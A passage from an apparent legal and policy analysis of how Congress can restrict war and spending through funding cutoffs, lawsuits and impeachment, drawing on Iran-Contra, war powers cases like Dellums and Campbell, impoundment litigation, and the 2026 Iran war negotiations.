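No comparable penalty applies to an officer who keeps fighting after the sixtieth day. Certifying officers are personally liable if they pay for something Congress has banned. This liability helps Congress cut off money for a war, though it doesn't help against impoundment.

These penalties are mostly a threat. The Justice Department has apparently never prosecuted anyone under the Antideficiency Act. An official who relied on an OLC opinion would be hard to convict of a willful violation, and the President could pardon him. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so a budget officer who approved banned spending in 2027 could still be charged years after Trump leaves office.

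In 2014, Barack Obama's administration ignored such a restriction when it released five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held in Afghanistan. A spending law barred the use of money for such transfers unless the Defense Department told Congress thirty days in advance, which it had not done. GAO concluded that the department had violated the restriction and also the Antideficiency Act, because it had no money available for the transfer. The department replied that the Justice Department had advised it that the transfer was lawful, and nobody faced charges.

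### Iran-Contra

Ronald Reagan's administration evaded the restrictions when Congress cut off money for the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. The restrictions came in a series of provisions named after Representative Edward Boland. The first, in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". The administration continued the aid, saying its purpose was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador.

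In October 1984 Congress removed the reference to purpose. The new provision barred the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from supporting military operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the President's foreign policy office, then took over this support. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff, organized weapons deliveries using money from private donors and foreign governments, including about $32 million from Saudi Arabia. He also used profits from secret American arms sales to Iran.

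The administration's lawyers could make two arguments that this was legal. One was that the NSC was not an agency involved in intelligence activities, as the lawyer for a presidential oversight board concluded in 1985. The other was that a ban on spending appropriated money did not cover donations. Both arguments are weak. The NSC staff was running a covert operation that Congress had just taken away from the CIA. The arms profits came from selling government property, so they belonged in the Treasury and no one could spend them without an appropriation. And if a President could replace missing appropriations with gifts from foreign kings, Congress would have little control over spending.

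After the operation became public in November 1986, prosecutors won convictions of North and his superior, John Poindexter, for offenses such as obstructing Congress. Appeals courts overturned both men's convictions, and no one went to prison for spending money in breach of the Boland provisions. Still, the cutoff constrained the administration, which had to use a small secret network to do what the CIA had done with a large budget. The scandal also badly damaged Reagan's presidency.

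### The limits of a cutoff

The veto is the main obstacle to cutting off a war's money. In 2007 a newly Democratic Congress passed a war funding bill with a timetable for leaving Iraq. George W. Bush vetoed it, the House fell far short of an override, and a few weeks later Congress gave him the money without the timetable. Nixon had accepted a cutoff date in 1973 because Congress was prepared to let the government close. In 2007 Democrats were unwilling to leave troops in the field without money, which is the motive Wyzanski had described.

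Presidents can also look for other funds. The annual defense appropriation lets the Pentagon transfer several billion dollars between accounts for unforeseen needs, provided Congress has not denied money for the same item. In 2019 Congress gave Trump much less than he wanted for a border wall, and he used transfers to add $2.5 billion. The Supreme Court let him spend it while lawsuits continued. A cutoff that covered only money in "this Act" would still let a president use earlier appropriations and transfers, so the drafters in 1973 extended the ban to money from any other act.

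The last limit is a constitutional claim that Congress may not use its control of money to stop the commander in chief from defending American forces. The claim is strongest where a ban would leave soldiers under fire unable to shoot back. It is weaker as a general rule because the Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, which suggests the Framers expected Congress to reconsider military spending often. Executive Functions notes that presidents have claimed in signing statements that they retain some constitutional authority despite such restrictions.

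Gerald Ford acted on a claim of this kind. In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, and Ford sent Marines to recover its crew and bombed the Cambodian mainland. The 1973 ban on combat in Cambodia was still law and had no exception for rescues. Ford relied on his power as commander in chief, and Congress, which largely approved of the rescue, did nothing. The later cutoffs all made an exception for protecting Americans, which avoids the constitutional dispute but lets a President argue that any operation falls under the exception.

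### The December 2026 talks

Congress's position in late 2026 is similar to its position in June 1973. The government's temporary funding runs out after 11 December, and Republicans need Democratic votes in the Senate to extend it. On 1 December Democratic senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley announced an amendment that would bar the Defense Department from spending money on any use of force against Iran until Congress authorizes the war. *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (2026), from Merkley's office, lists exceptions for defense against an attack, intelligence activities, "non-operational support" to allies and the evacuation of Americans.

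The drafters tried to prevent the arguments that followed the April ceasefire. They define a use of force as "any military operation or activity by the United States" and name a naval blockade as one example, so the ban would apply even if no one had exchanged fire. The administration would have to tell Congress within three days of any defensive operation, according to ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran* (2026).

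But the exceptions are broad enough that they could weaken the ban. Trump has repeatedly called the whole war defensive, and he described the July strikes the same way. The ban also covers only the Defense Department and exempts intelligence activities, so it would not stop the CIA from conducting covert attacks. The first Boland provision named both the CIA and the Defense Department.

In return, Democrats have offered part of the money the Pentagon wants to replace its depleted munitions. Some Republicans are receptive. Josh Hawley of Missouri told the Associated Press that the proposal "seems pretty sensible to me". *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits* (Henderson, 2026) cites a Roll Call report that Republicans seemed open to some limits on offensive operations but would not accept interference with the blockade. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations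 Committee, said he would not back a measure that Trump opposes.

The blockade is therefore the most important point in the negotiations. If Congress banned offensive strikes but left the blockade alone, American warships would stay within Iran's range, Iran would probably shoot at some of them, and the exception for defense would let the United States shoot back. A deal on these terms would permit the sequence of events most likely to restart the war. The administration's lawyers could also argue, as the court did in *Holtzman*, that Congress had approved whatever it chose not to ban. Congress could easily answer that argument by adding a sentence, modeled on section 8(a)(1), stating that the law does not authorize any hostilities.

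The talks continued into the final week. On 6 December, Political Wire's *Top Republicans Eye a Deal to Restrict Iran War Funding* (2026) quoted a CNN report that senior Republicans were in serious discussions with Democrats and White House officials about limiting the war's funding in exchange for tens of billions of dollars for the Pentagon. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had hoped to finish over the weekend. Negotiators were also considering a stopgap of about a week and a narrow extension of government funding, probably until March.

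Trump would have to sign any agreement, and the Associated Press reported that he had shown little willingness to end the blockade. Dillard (2026) reported in the Washington Post article *GOP leaders signal openness to cutting off Iran war funding* that it was unclear whether the administration would obey a cutoff or look for other funds. Democrats disagreed about how hard to push. Duckworth said she would vote against even a temporary bill without her restrictions, while Kaine did not want a shutdown.

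### What the incoming Congress could do

Once Democrats control both chambers in January 2027, their strongest power will be to withhold funding. Trump said in an interview reported by The Jerusalem Post's *US Congress in talks to restrict military funding against Iran* that money for the campaign would last until about the end of January. If he is right, he will then need a new funding bill, which Democrats can decline to pass. A government funding extension that ends in March would give them a second opportunity.

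Passing a cutoff will remain difficult. Anderson notes that Democrats will still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster on their own, and he expects them to wait for bills that Trump is reluctant to veto. Just Security supports two bills to rewrite the War Powers Resolution that would automatically cut off money for unauthorized hostilities, except for up to twenty days of self-defense. Congress would no longer need to assemble a majority against each war, but Trump could veto the reform itself.

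Refusing to provide new money is also less precise than banning its use. During a shutdown, the Antideficiency Act lets officials continue work needed to protect human life or property, and the military keeps operating, though its members often wait for their pay. An old law on military supplies lets the Pentagon commit to buying food, fuel and other necessities for the current year without an appropriation. A President determined to continue a war could use these exceptions and any money he could transfer from other accounts, so an enacted ban covering all the Pentagon's money would constrain him more than a refusal to provide new funds.

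## Why courts seldom decide these disputes

A funding cutoff binds the President, but if he spends the money anyway, someone has to persuade a judge to stop him. Federal courts rule only on live disputes between parties with something at stake, and judges have developed several doctrines for dismissing cases that do not meet this requirement. Government lawyers usually raise several at once, so a suit can fail before a judge considers whether the war or the withholding of funds is legal.

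| Doctrine | What it requires | A case that turned on it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The plaintiff has a concrete, personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy | *Raines v. Byrd* (1997): six members of Congress could not challenge a law for weakening Congress |
| Ripeness | The dispute has developed far enough to need a ruling now | *Dellums v. Bush* (1990): Congress had not yet taken a position on war with Iraq |
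| Political question | The Constitution does not leave the issue to the other branches, and judges have a workable legal standard for deciding it | *Crockett v. Reagan* (1982): a judge would not decide whether American advisers in El Salvador were in hostilities |
| Cause of action | Some law entitles this kind of plaintiff to sue over this kind of wrong | The foreign aid cases of 2025: grantees probably could not sue to enforce the Impoundment Control Act (ICA) |

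A case can also become *moot* if the dispute ends before the court rules. This often happens in suits over short wars and over budget orders that officials can withdraw.

### The Gulf War suit

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, President George H. W. Bush sent about 230,000 troops to the Persian Gulf, and in November he announced reinforcements that would let him attack. Fifty-three representatives and one senator asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to forbid an attack that Congress had not authorized. In *Dellums v. Bush* (1990), Judge Harold Greene rejected most of the government's defenses, including the Justice Department's argument that only the political branches could tell a "war" from an "offensive military attack". Greene replied that this would leave Congress's power to declare war "at the mercy of a semantic decision by the Executive", and he had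 no hesitation in calling an invasion by several hundred thousand troops a war.

Greene also found that the members had standing, because they could lose their vote on going to war. The government argued that they should use Congress's other powers. Greene answered that these plaintiffs had no practical way to cut off funds or impeach the President, and that neither step would give them a vote before the fighting started. Eleven law professors had urged him to hear the case, in a brief later published as Ackerman, Chayes and colleagues (1991), *Ronald V. Dellums v. George Bush (D.D.C. 1990)*. One of them, Harold Koh, defended the Libyan operation for Barack Obama twenty years later.

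In *Dellums v. Bush* (1990), members of Congress sued to stop President George H. W. Bush from attacking Iraq without congressional authorization. Judge Harold Greene held that the case was not ripe, partly because the plaintiffs were only about a tenth of Congress. He borrowed a test from Justice Lewis Powell's opinion in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), a dispute over ending a defense treaty with Taiwan. Powell thought courts should wait until each branch had asserted its authority and the two had reached an impasse. If Greene had stopped Bush when most members of Congress were content to leave the decision to the President, the court would have forced a choice on them. He therefore required plaintiffs who made up or represented a majority of Congress. He also doubted that Bush had committed himself to attack, since talks with Iraq were still planned. Congress authorized the war on 12 January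 1991, so Greene never had to decide how he would rule if a majority sued.

Judge Joyce Hens Green had made a similar offer in *Crockett*. She declined to resolve conflicting accounts of what a few dozen advisers were doing in El Salvador, but wrote that a court could properly decide the dispute if Congress passed a resolution to withdraw the forces and the President disregarded it. The events of June 2026 come close to that situation, but she was writing a year before *Chadha*, when a concurrent resolution under section 5(c) still looked binding.

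### Members who sue on their own

The Supreme Court made it much harder for members of Congress to sue in *Raines*. Six members who had voted against the Line Item Veto Act, which let the president cancel items of spending, sued the day after it took effect. The act itself invited members of Congress to sue, but the Court ruled, seven to two, that the six had no standing. They had lost no private right, any loss of power fell on Congress as a whole, and they could still try to repeal the act. The Court struck down the act a year later, in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), where the plaintiffs had standing because they had lost money under it.

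*Raines* left one narrow exception, based on the 1939 case *Coleman v. Miller*. The Kansas Senate had split 20 to 20 on ratifying a constitutional amendment, and the lieutenant governor broke the tie in favor. The Supreme Court let the senators who had voted no challenge his vote because, if they were right, their votes had defeated ratification, but the state was treating the amendment as ratified. Legislators may sue if they had enough votes to pass or defeat a measure and the government has completely nullified those votes.

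Thirty-one opponents of the Kosovo air war tried to use this exception in 1999. The House had voted 427 to 2 against declaring war and had refused to authorize the air strikes, and the challengers argued that Bill Clinton nullified those votes by continuing to bomb. But on the same day, the House had also refused, by 290 to 139, to order a withdrawal. All three D.C. Circuit judges ruled against the challengers in *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), but each wrote a separate opinion and they disagreed about most of the reasoning.

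Judge Laurence Silberman wrote for the court that nullifying a vote means treating a defeated measure as if it had passed. Clinton had not done that, because he claimed to be using his own constitutional powers. The members also still had "ample legislative power" to stop the war, since they could pass a law against it, cut off its funds or impeach the President. Silberman did not mention that the President could veto the law or the cutoff.

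Judge Raymond Randolph thought this reasoning was illogical, like telling someone he did not lose yesterday's battle because he can fight again tomorrow. He denied standing for a different reason. The vote against declaring war had an effect, he wrote, because it denied Clinton the special powers that statutes give a President in a declared war, such as the power to take over transport systems. As for the 60-day limit, the members were really complaining that the President had broken a law, and Randolph was wary of letting them sue whenever that happened. He also considered the case moot because the bombing had ended.

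In a concurrence that no other judge joined, Silberman argued that nobody could bring such a case. He saw no usable test for "war" or "hostilities", and he doubted that judges could work out who had started a conflict. He found the 1973 House report unhelpful because soldiers facing any potentially hostile force can expect to come under fire.

Judge David Tatel agreed that precedent denied these plaintiffs standing, but he thought a court could decide the question for a plaintiff who had standing. Since 1800, judges had been deciding whether fighting amounted to war, first in cases about captured ships and later in cases about insurance policies. The facts were also clear. Clinton had reported the air strikes, his defense secretary had told senators that "we're engaged in combat", and 800 aircraft had flown more than 20,000 missions. Tatel's argument is the more persuasive one for a war on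 that scale. Courts give meaning to phrases like "unreasonable searches" by deciding cases, and they could do the same for "war". Silberman's doubts are more persuasive for small operations, or for a blockade during a ceasefire.

History also supports Tatel. Ruhl finds that courts readily took up war powers questions early on but retreated from them after 1945. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court ruled against a Navy captain who had seized a ship on the President's orders, because the orders went beyond what Congress had authorized.

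### Libya, and a soldier's suit

In June 2011 Dennis Kucinich and nine other House members from both parties sued over the war in Libya. Judge Reggie Walton dismissed *Kucinich v. Obama* that October for lack of standing and complained about spending scarce time on questions that earlier cases had settled. The plaintiffs would probably have failed Greene's test too, because the House had rejected Kucinich's proposal to withdraw.

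In *Campbell* the members had warned that if they could not sue, only soldiers could. Captain Nathan Smith, an Army intelligence officer in Kuwait, brought such a suit in 2016. He supported the campaign against the Islamic State, but he believed that it had continued illegally past the sixtieth day and that taking part violated his oath to defend the Constitution. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly dismissed *Smith v. Obama*. She held that Smith had no injury because obeying orders would not break his oath, even if the President had continued the operation unlawfully. She also considered it a political question whether older statutes authorizing force covered the Islamic State. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit vacated her ruling because Smith had left active duty, which made the case moot.

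Smith's approval of the campaign may have weakened his claim to standing. During the Vietnam War, courts heard cases brought by soldiers who objected to being sent into danger, as in *Orlando v. Laird*. A sailor ordered to the blockade of Iran could make the same objection and would have a stronger claim to standing than Smith did, but would still have to overcome the political question doctrine.

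### Can a whole chamber sue?

In *Raines*, the Supreme Court gave "some importance" to the fact that neither chamber had authorized the suit and both opposed it. It did not say how much difference authorization would make.

In 2019, the House sued to stop Trump from spending more on his border wall than Congress had provided. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but in September 2020 the D.C. Circuit allowed part of it to proceed. The judges reasoned that money can leave the Treasury only if both chambers agree, and that the administration had bypassed the House's consent. The House could therefore sue over spending without an appropriation, but not merely because the administration had violated a statute in its spending decisions. After Joe Biden stopped building the wall, the Supreme Court vacated the ruling in October 2021 and had the case dismissed as moot. The decision no longer binds any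 court, though a judge could still find it persuasive.

The reasoning would apply only partly to war. A president who goes to war without the House's agreement also bypasses it. But the Constitution explicitly requires an appropriation for spending, while the executive denies that every use of force needs Congress's approval. The Supreme Court also held in *Virginia House of Delegates v. Bethune-Hill* (2019) that one chamber could not assert interests belonging to the whole legislature, and the power to declare war belongs to both chambers. A joint suit by the House and the Senate would avoid that last problem.

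### The 2026 suits over Iran

In July 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks introduced a resolution to make the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, go to court. *Directing the initiation of litigation for actions by the President* (Meeks, 2026) lists three subjects for the suit: the hostilities Trump reported on 2 March, the 60-day limit, and the June resolution, House Concurrent Resolution 86. It describes the March hostilities as "ongoing", rejecting the idea that a new war began in July. According to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Drops Resolution Compelling Speaker Johnson* (Meeks's office, 2026), a suit led by the Speaker would help with standing. But the House's lawyers would work at the direction of Johnson, who would be suing against his will. The House does not appear to have voted on Meeks's resolution. Once Democrats control the chamber in January, a willing Speaker could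 bring the case.

Such a suit would be stronger than *Campbell*. In 1999 the House had refused to order a withdrawal. In 2026 majorities of both chambers directed one, and the President treated their votes as worthless. That resembles the Kansas case and meets the condition that Greene and Green set. The government would reply that section 5(c) is void, so the votes had no legal effect to nullify. Judges are supposed to assume that a plaintiff's legal claim is correct when they decide standing, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Campbell*, but they would still face the question of section 5(c)'s validity at the merits stage. The government could also cite the Senate's later refusals to pass similar measures as evidence that the impasse is over.

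The claim under the 60-day limit does not depend on a doubtful provision, but *Campbell* treated such a claim as a complaint that the President had broken an existing law, which gives members no standing. The House would have to persuade the court that an injury to a whole chamber is different.

A private advocacy group, NIAC Action, has also sued. On 24 September, as the Senate prepared to reject another resolution against the war, the group asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional. It filed on behalf of Iranian Americans, according to *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz 2026). The group relies on the clause that gives Congress the power to declare war, so the court would have to decide what a "war" is but would not have to interpret "hostilities". Opposition to a war does not give anyone standing, so the group must first show that particular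 people it represents have a concrete injury, such as relatives killed in the bombing. On Silberman's view, no plaintiff could succeed. No court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December.

### Who may sue over withheld money

Standing is a smaller obstacle in spending disputes, because withholding funds usually costs someone money. New York City, which won *Train v. City of New York* in 1975, had lost sewage grants. The administration now argues mainly that people who lose money have no cause of action.

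Trump froze most foreign aid in January 2025, and groups that had been promised some of it sued. Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to make the money available, relying on the separation of powers. In August a D.C. Circuit panel reversed him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the groups' constitutional claim was in substance a claim that the President had broken spending statutes. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court had held that a President who exceeds his power under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The panel concluded that the groups therefore needed a law that let them enforce those statutes, and that the Impoundment Control Act (ICA) was not one.

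*Dalton* distinguished *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, because Truman had claimed no statutory power. The executive therefore has a reason to defend a withholding under the ICA, which keeps the dispute statutory. If it relied instead on Vought's claim that the act is unconstitutional, the case would be closer to *Youngstown*, and the plaintiffs would have a stronger constitutional claim.

The panel first wrote that only the Comptroller General could sue over impoundments. According to Roll Call's *Housing groups challenge Trump funding clawback* (2026), it removed that statement later that month and left the question open. The groups then relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people harmed by unlawful agency action sue, and Ali again ordered the administration to spend expiring funds. On 26 September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended his order for the roughly $4 billion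 covered by Trump's pocket rescission. The majority thought the government had made a sufficient showing that the ICA bars such suits, and three justices dissented. The Supreme Court's order was provisional, but it had a large practical effect because the money was due to expire four days later.

The first argument against the majority's reading is that the third of the ICA's four opening disclaimers provides that the act does not affect "the claims or defenses of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". Private plaintiffs were already suing over Nixon's impoundments in 1974, and it would be odd if a law passed to stop impoundment had ended later plaintiffs' right to sue. The government can answer that Congress created a detailed procedure for the Comptroller General, including a 25-day wait, and would not have wanted anyone else to skip it. That answer has some logic, but a court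 would have to infer a ban on private suits that the disclaimer seems to rule out.

If the Court makes its provisional view final, a grantee could not enforce the ICA even after GAO had found the withholding illegal. The dispute could reach a judge only if the Comptroller General chose to sue and a court allowed the suit.

### Rulings since the 2025 order

The Supreme Court told lower courts in July 2025 that its interim orders should guide them in similar cases, so plaintiffs now look for claims that do not depend on the ICA. Some of these claims have worked. Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid* reports that a judge in Washington dismissed three claims and let fifteen proceed in a suit over the mass termination of foreign aid grants and contracts. By the end of September 2026, the D.C. Circuit had not decided an appeal over the 2025 pocket rescission.

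Other plaintiffs won early rulings that were later vacated. In January 2025 an OMB memorandum ordered a pause on a wide range of federal grants and loans, and a judge blocked it. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the case was moot because OMB had withdrawn the memorandum, and it vacated the block, as Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reported. An agency can therefore withdraw a challenged order and leave no ruling that would count against a later one.

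Ten housing organizations brought the first suit over the pocket rescission of September 2026. The National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) concerns a program that helps people buy homes and avoid foreclosure. Trump proposed to cancel $56.1 million of the program's $57.5 million, which officials had expected to divide among about 175 organizations. The plaintiffs argue that the ICA does not allow pocket rescissions and that the administration was punishing them for their views. The second is a free speech claim that would survive even if the ICA bars private suits. Some evidence supports it. The White House called one plaintiff, Housing Action Illinois, "a radical left NGO" when it announced the cuts, according to Miller's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*.

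Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline late on 30 September, hours before the money would have lapsed. She wrote that she was not yet able to grant or deny what the groups wanted, and she suspended the deadline so that the money would still be available when she could (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). The government objected that a court has no power to override deadlines set by Congress, although the administration was using one of those deadlines to cancel spending Congress had approved.

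Cobb's order kept the case alive, which the 2025 plaintiffs had not managed to do in the dispute over their money. But it covered only about 7 percent of the $810 million in the September message, and there appears to have been no further ruling in the case by early December. Executive Watch (2026) argues in *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*, a commentary critical of the administration, that Trump repeated the tactic because he had got away with it the first time.

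### What judicial silence means

A court that dismisses a case for lack of standing, or because it is unripe or moot, does not decide whether the President acted legally. In its opinion on Kosovo, published ten months after *Campbell*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) acknowledged that neither court in the case had reached the merits, and then gave the executive's own answer to the legal question.

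On a contrary view, OLC's answer becomes the law in practice when no court will rule, because the agencies must follow it. Officials plan budgets and operations around it, and later lawyers cite what they did. *A Huge Grab of Power* (Barry-Jester, 2026) gives an example from foreign aid. Congress had directed the State Department to spend $524 million on family planning, $165 million on nutrition and $109 million on neglected tropical diseases, and officials made little or no effort to spend it. Cerin Lindgrensavage, a former Justice Department lawyer, told Barry-Jester that Congress is supposed to win such a dispute under the law, but that the president is winning now.

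This accurately describes how the government behaves. It also has some legal force where the Constitution is unclear, because the executive will cite the unchallenged practice as evidence of its powers. It is much weaker as a claim about statutes. A new President can withdraw an OLC opinion, and if a plaintiff who can sue brings a case, the court owes the opinion no deference. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean, even when an agency has long read them differently.

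The executive also helps keep courts from deciding these disputes. In *Campbell*, its lawyers argued only that the court could not hear the claim that the war was illegal. When the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case, the Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* presented it as a dispute about mootness and the standing of individual members of Congress, and the Court declined to hear it. The executive cannot fairly treat a dismissal as a ruling that a war was legal when it asked the court not to decide that question.

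## Impeachment as a judgment of illegality

When the D.C. Circuit dismissed the suit over the Kosovo air war, Judge Silberman noted that Congress could still impeach the President. Impeachment looks like the strongest way for Congress to declare that an official has broken the law, because the President cannot veto it and it can remove the official from office. Past cases give little support to reading the result as Congress's final verdict on whether the conduct was legal, though that reading is natural because the House brings charges, the Senate holds a trial, and each senator votes "guilty" or "not guilty".

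### Two votes and no appeal

The Constitution lets Congress remove the President, the Vice President and other civil officers for "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". The House votes first, and a simple majority can adopt *articles of impeachment*, each a separate charge. Any member can force the House to deal with articles within two meeting days, but a majority can then *table* them, which defeats them, or send them to a committee.

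Senators then try the case under oath, with the Chief Justice presiding if the accused is the President. Conviction on a single article takes two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all attend, and removes the official at once. The Senate can also bar the official from future office, but it can impose no other penalty.

The phrase "high Crimes and Misdemeanors" has no statutory definition. Representative Al Green argues in his 2026 resolution about the Iran war, *Impeaching President Donald J. Trump for high crimes and misdemeanors*, that such offenses "need not be criminal or statutory". Most scholars agree, and also think many violations of law are too minor to be impeachable.

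The Supreme Court refused to review Senate impeachment trials in *Nixon v. United States* (1993). Walter Nixon, a federal judge unrelated to President Richard Nixon, had gone to prison for lying to a grand jury but would not resign. A committee of twelve senators heard the witnesses before the full Senate convicted him. He argued that the Constitution's word "try" required every senator to hear the evidence. Chief Justice William Rehnquist answered that the Constitution gives the Senate "the sole Power to try all Impeachments" and that "try" was too vague to give judges a standard. He added that judges should not supervise impeachment because it is the main check on them, and that a lawsuit over a President's removal could leave the country in turmoil.

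Nixon lost unanimously, but three justices left room for judicial review. Byron White and Harry Blackmun would have decided his claim and rejected it, and David Souter thought a court might step in if the Senate convicted someone by coin toss, for example. In practice, though, nobody can correct the Senate if it gets the law wrong.

### Andrew Johnson and an invalid statute

In 1867 Congress passed the Tenure of Office Act over President Andrew Johnson's veto. The act required the Senate's consent before a President could dismiss many officials whom the Senate had confirmed, and called a violation a "high misdemeanor", echoing the impeachment clause. In February 1868 Johnson dismissed Secretary of War Edwin Stanton, who sided with Congress in its fight with Johnson over how to govern the defeated South. The Senate had already refused its consent. Three days later the House impeached Johnson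 by 126 to 47, and most of the eleven articles concerned Stanton.

Johnson's lawyers argued that the act was unconstitutional and that he had wanted a court to test it. They also argued that it did not protect Stanton, because it covered cabinet members only during the term of the President who appointed them, and Abraham Lincoln had appointed Stanton. The Senate voted 35 to 19 for conviction on each of three articles, one vote short of two-thirds. Seven Republicans voted to acquit. One of them, Lyman Trumbull of Illinois, wrote that the law did not cover Stanton and warned against removing a President on insufficient grounds. Other senators disliked Benjamin Wade, the Senate's president pro tempore, who would have replaced Johnson.

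In *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a dismissed postmaster, the Supreme Court declared that the 1867 act had been invalid. The House had therefore impeached a President, and 35 senators had voted to remove him, largely for breaking a void law. One more vote in the Senate would have removed him, 58 years before *Myers*. But the acquittal did not establish that Johnson was right about the Constitution, since a senator could have voted to acquit because he read the statute narrowly or worried about Wade becoming President.

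Johnson's case should make Congress's defenders cautious about dismissing Vought's claim that the ICA is unconstitutional, because a President who breaks a statute he considers void sometimes turns out to be right. But Vought's claim depends on arguments about spending, which are much weaker than Johnson's argument about dismissing his own cabinet.

### The secret bombing of Cambodia

In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee approved three articles of impeachment against Richard Nixon, for obstruction of justice, abuse of power, and defiance of its subpoenas. Representative John Conyers proposed another, on the bombing of Cambodia that began in March 1969. According to American Heritage, a history magazine, American B-52s attacked the country 3,695 times over fourteen months, while Nixon insisted that the United States had not intervened there. The secret came out in July 1973, after a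 retired major, Hal Knight, revealed that he had helped falsify flight records.

The committee rejected the article on 30 July by 26 votes to 12, with all 17 Republicans and nine of the 21 Democrats voting against it. The article charged Nixon with undermining Congress's powers over war and money by hiding the bombing and making false statements to Congress about it. Father Robert Drinan, a Massachusetts Democrat and Jesuit priest, stressed in the debate that the article did not ask members to condemn the war.

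Some of the opponents' reasons appear in the WPA Film Library's *Impeachment Hearings. House Judiciary Committee, July 30, 1974*. Lawrence Hogan, a Maryland Republican who had supported the other articles against Nixon, said the bombs had fallen on jungle where the border was hard to see, not on Cambodian citizens. One member credited the bombing with helping to end a war that Nixon had not started. Others noted that Nixon had told a few senior members of Congress about the bombing.

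The main legal argument against the article was that Congress had ratified the bombing by funding it and by agreeing to let it continue until 15 August 1973. Elizabeth Holtzman had just lost her own suit over Cambodia partly on that ground. She replied that Congress had taken those votes before the secret campaign became public on 16 July 1973, according to WPA Film Library's transcript, and that members could not ratify something they did not know about. Don Edwards, a California Democrat, added that Nixon's officials had apparently chosen to tell members who would keep quiet.

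Holtzman won that exchange, but the committee rejected the article without settling whether the bombing was legal. Members could have voted no because they thought Congress had consented or shared the blame, or because a divisive article about the war might weaken the case over Watergate. The committee's staff had also looked into Nixon's impoundments, but no member brought an article on them to a vote.

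### The Ukraine trial

On 18 December 2019 the House impeached Donald Trump for abuse of power (230 to 197) and obstruction of Congress (229 to 198). The first article charged that he had withheld military aid and a White House meeting to press Ukraine into announcing investigations that would help his reelection. Neither article mentioned the Impoundment Control Act (ICA).

On 16 January 2020, GAO decided that the hold was illegal, but it did not consider whether Trump wanted help with his reelection, the corrupt purpose the House had charged. Delaying the money for an ordinary foreign policy reason was already enough to break the act. A senator could therefore believe Trump's account of his motives and still accept everything in GAO's decision.

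Two days after the decision, Trump's lawyers filed an answer claiming that the articles "fail to allege any crime or violation of law whatsoever". The House managers, the members who prosecuted the case, cited GAO's finding in their brief and speeches. The defense could reply, correctly, that the House had not charged that violation, and also that OMB disagreed with GAO. If the House had waited a month or amended its articles, it could have presented the Senate with a specific statutory violation.

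Senators mostly responded to the finding along party lines. Democrats, including Chris Van Hollen, who had requested it from GAO, used it to argue for witnesses and documents. Republicans who discussed it generally played it down, and some pointed out that GAO had also faulted Barack Obama's administration. On 31 January the Senate voted 51 to 49 against calling witnesses. On 5 February it acquitted Trump by 52 to 48 on abuse of power and 53 to 47 on obstruction. Mitt Romney was the only Republican to vote guilty, and only on abuse of power.

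### Three questions in one vote

A senator may vote to acquit because they think the act was legal, that it was illegal but not grave enough to justify removal, or that removing the official would do more harm than good. The vote total doesn't show how many senators held each view, though senators sometimes explain their reasons in written statements.

In 2020, Republican senators Lamar Alexander of Tennessee and Marco Rubio of Florida gave reasons for acquitting Trump that did not depend on whether his hold on aid to Ukraine was legal. Alexander thought the House had proved that Trump withheld the aid at least partly to encourage an investigation. He called this "inappropriate" but not impeachable and wanted voters to decide. Rubio wrote that even conduct that meets the standard for impeachment may not justify removal, because removal can damage the country.

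In 2024 the Senate distinguished more sharply between breaking the law and committing an impeachable offense. The House had impeached Alejandro Mayorkas, Joe Biden's homeland security secretary, by a single vote for a "willful and systemic refusal to comply with the law" on immigration. Senate Democrats voted 51 to 48, without holding a trial, that this charge did not amount to a high crime or misdemeanor. Senators can also acquit because they think the Senate has no jurisdiction, as many did in the 1876 trial of William Belknap, the secretary of war, who had resigned just before the House impeached him.

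An acquittal therefore shows only that the House managers failed to persuade two-thirds of the senators to convict on the charge before them, not that the conduct was legal. It is even weaker evidence that Congress accepts a President's legal claims than a failed war powers resolution is, because senators have more reasons to vote against conviction. The executive branch's own lawyers at OLC accepted part of this in 2000, when they concluded that criminal prosecutors may charge a former President over conduct for which the Senate acquitted him.

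A conviction would be better evidence of illegality, particularly if the article named the statute and senators of both parties supported it. But it would not settle what the law is. The Johnson case shows that a large majority can be wrong about the law, and judges in later cases would not have to follow the Senate's reading.

### Articles over Iran and impoundment

Members of the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, introduced several sets of articles of impeachment over war or withheld money. The House had adopted none of them by early December 2026.

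| Introduced | Official | Sponsor | Charge on war or spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Trump | Shri Thanedar, Democrat | Taking over Congress's power to appropriate money | Thanedar dropped his attempt to force a vote |
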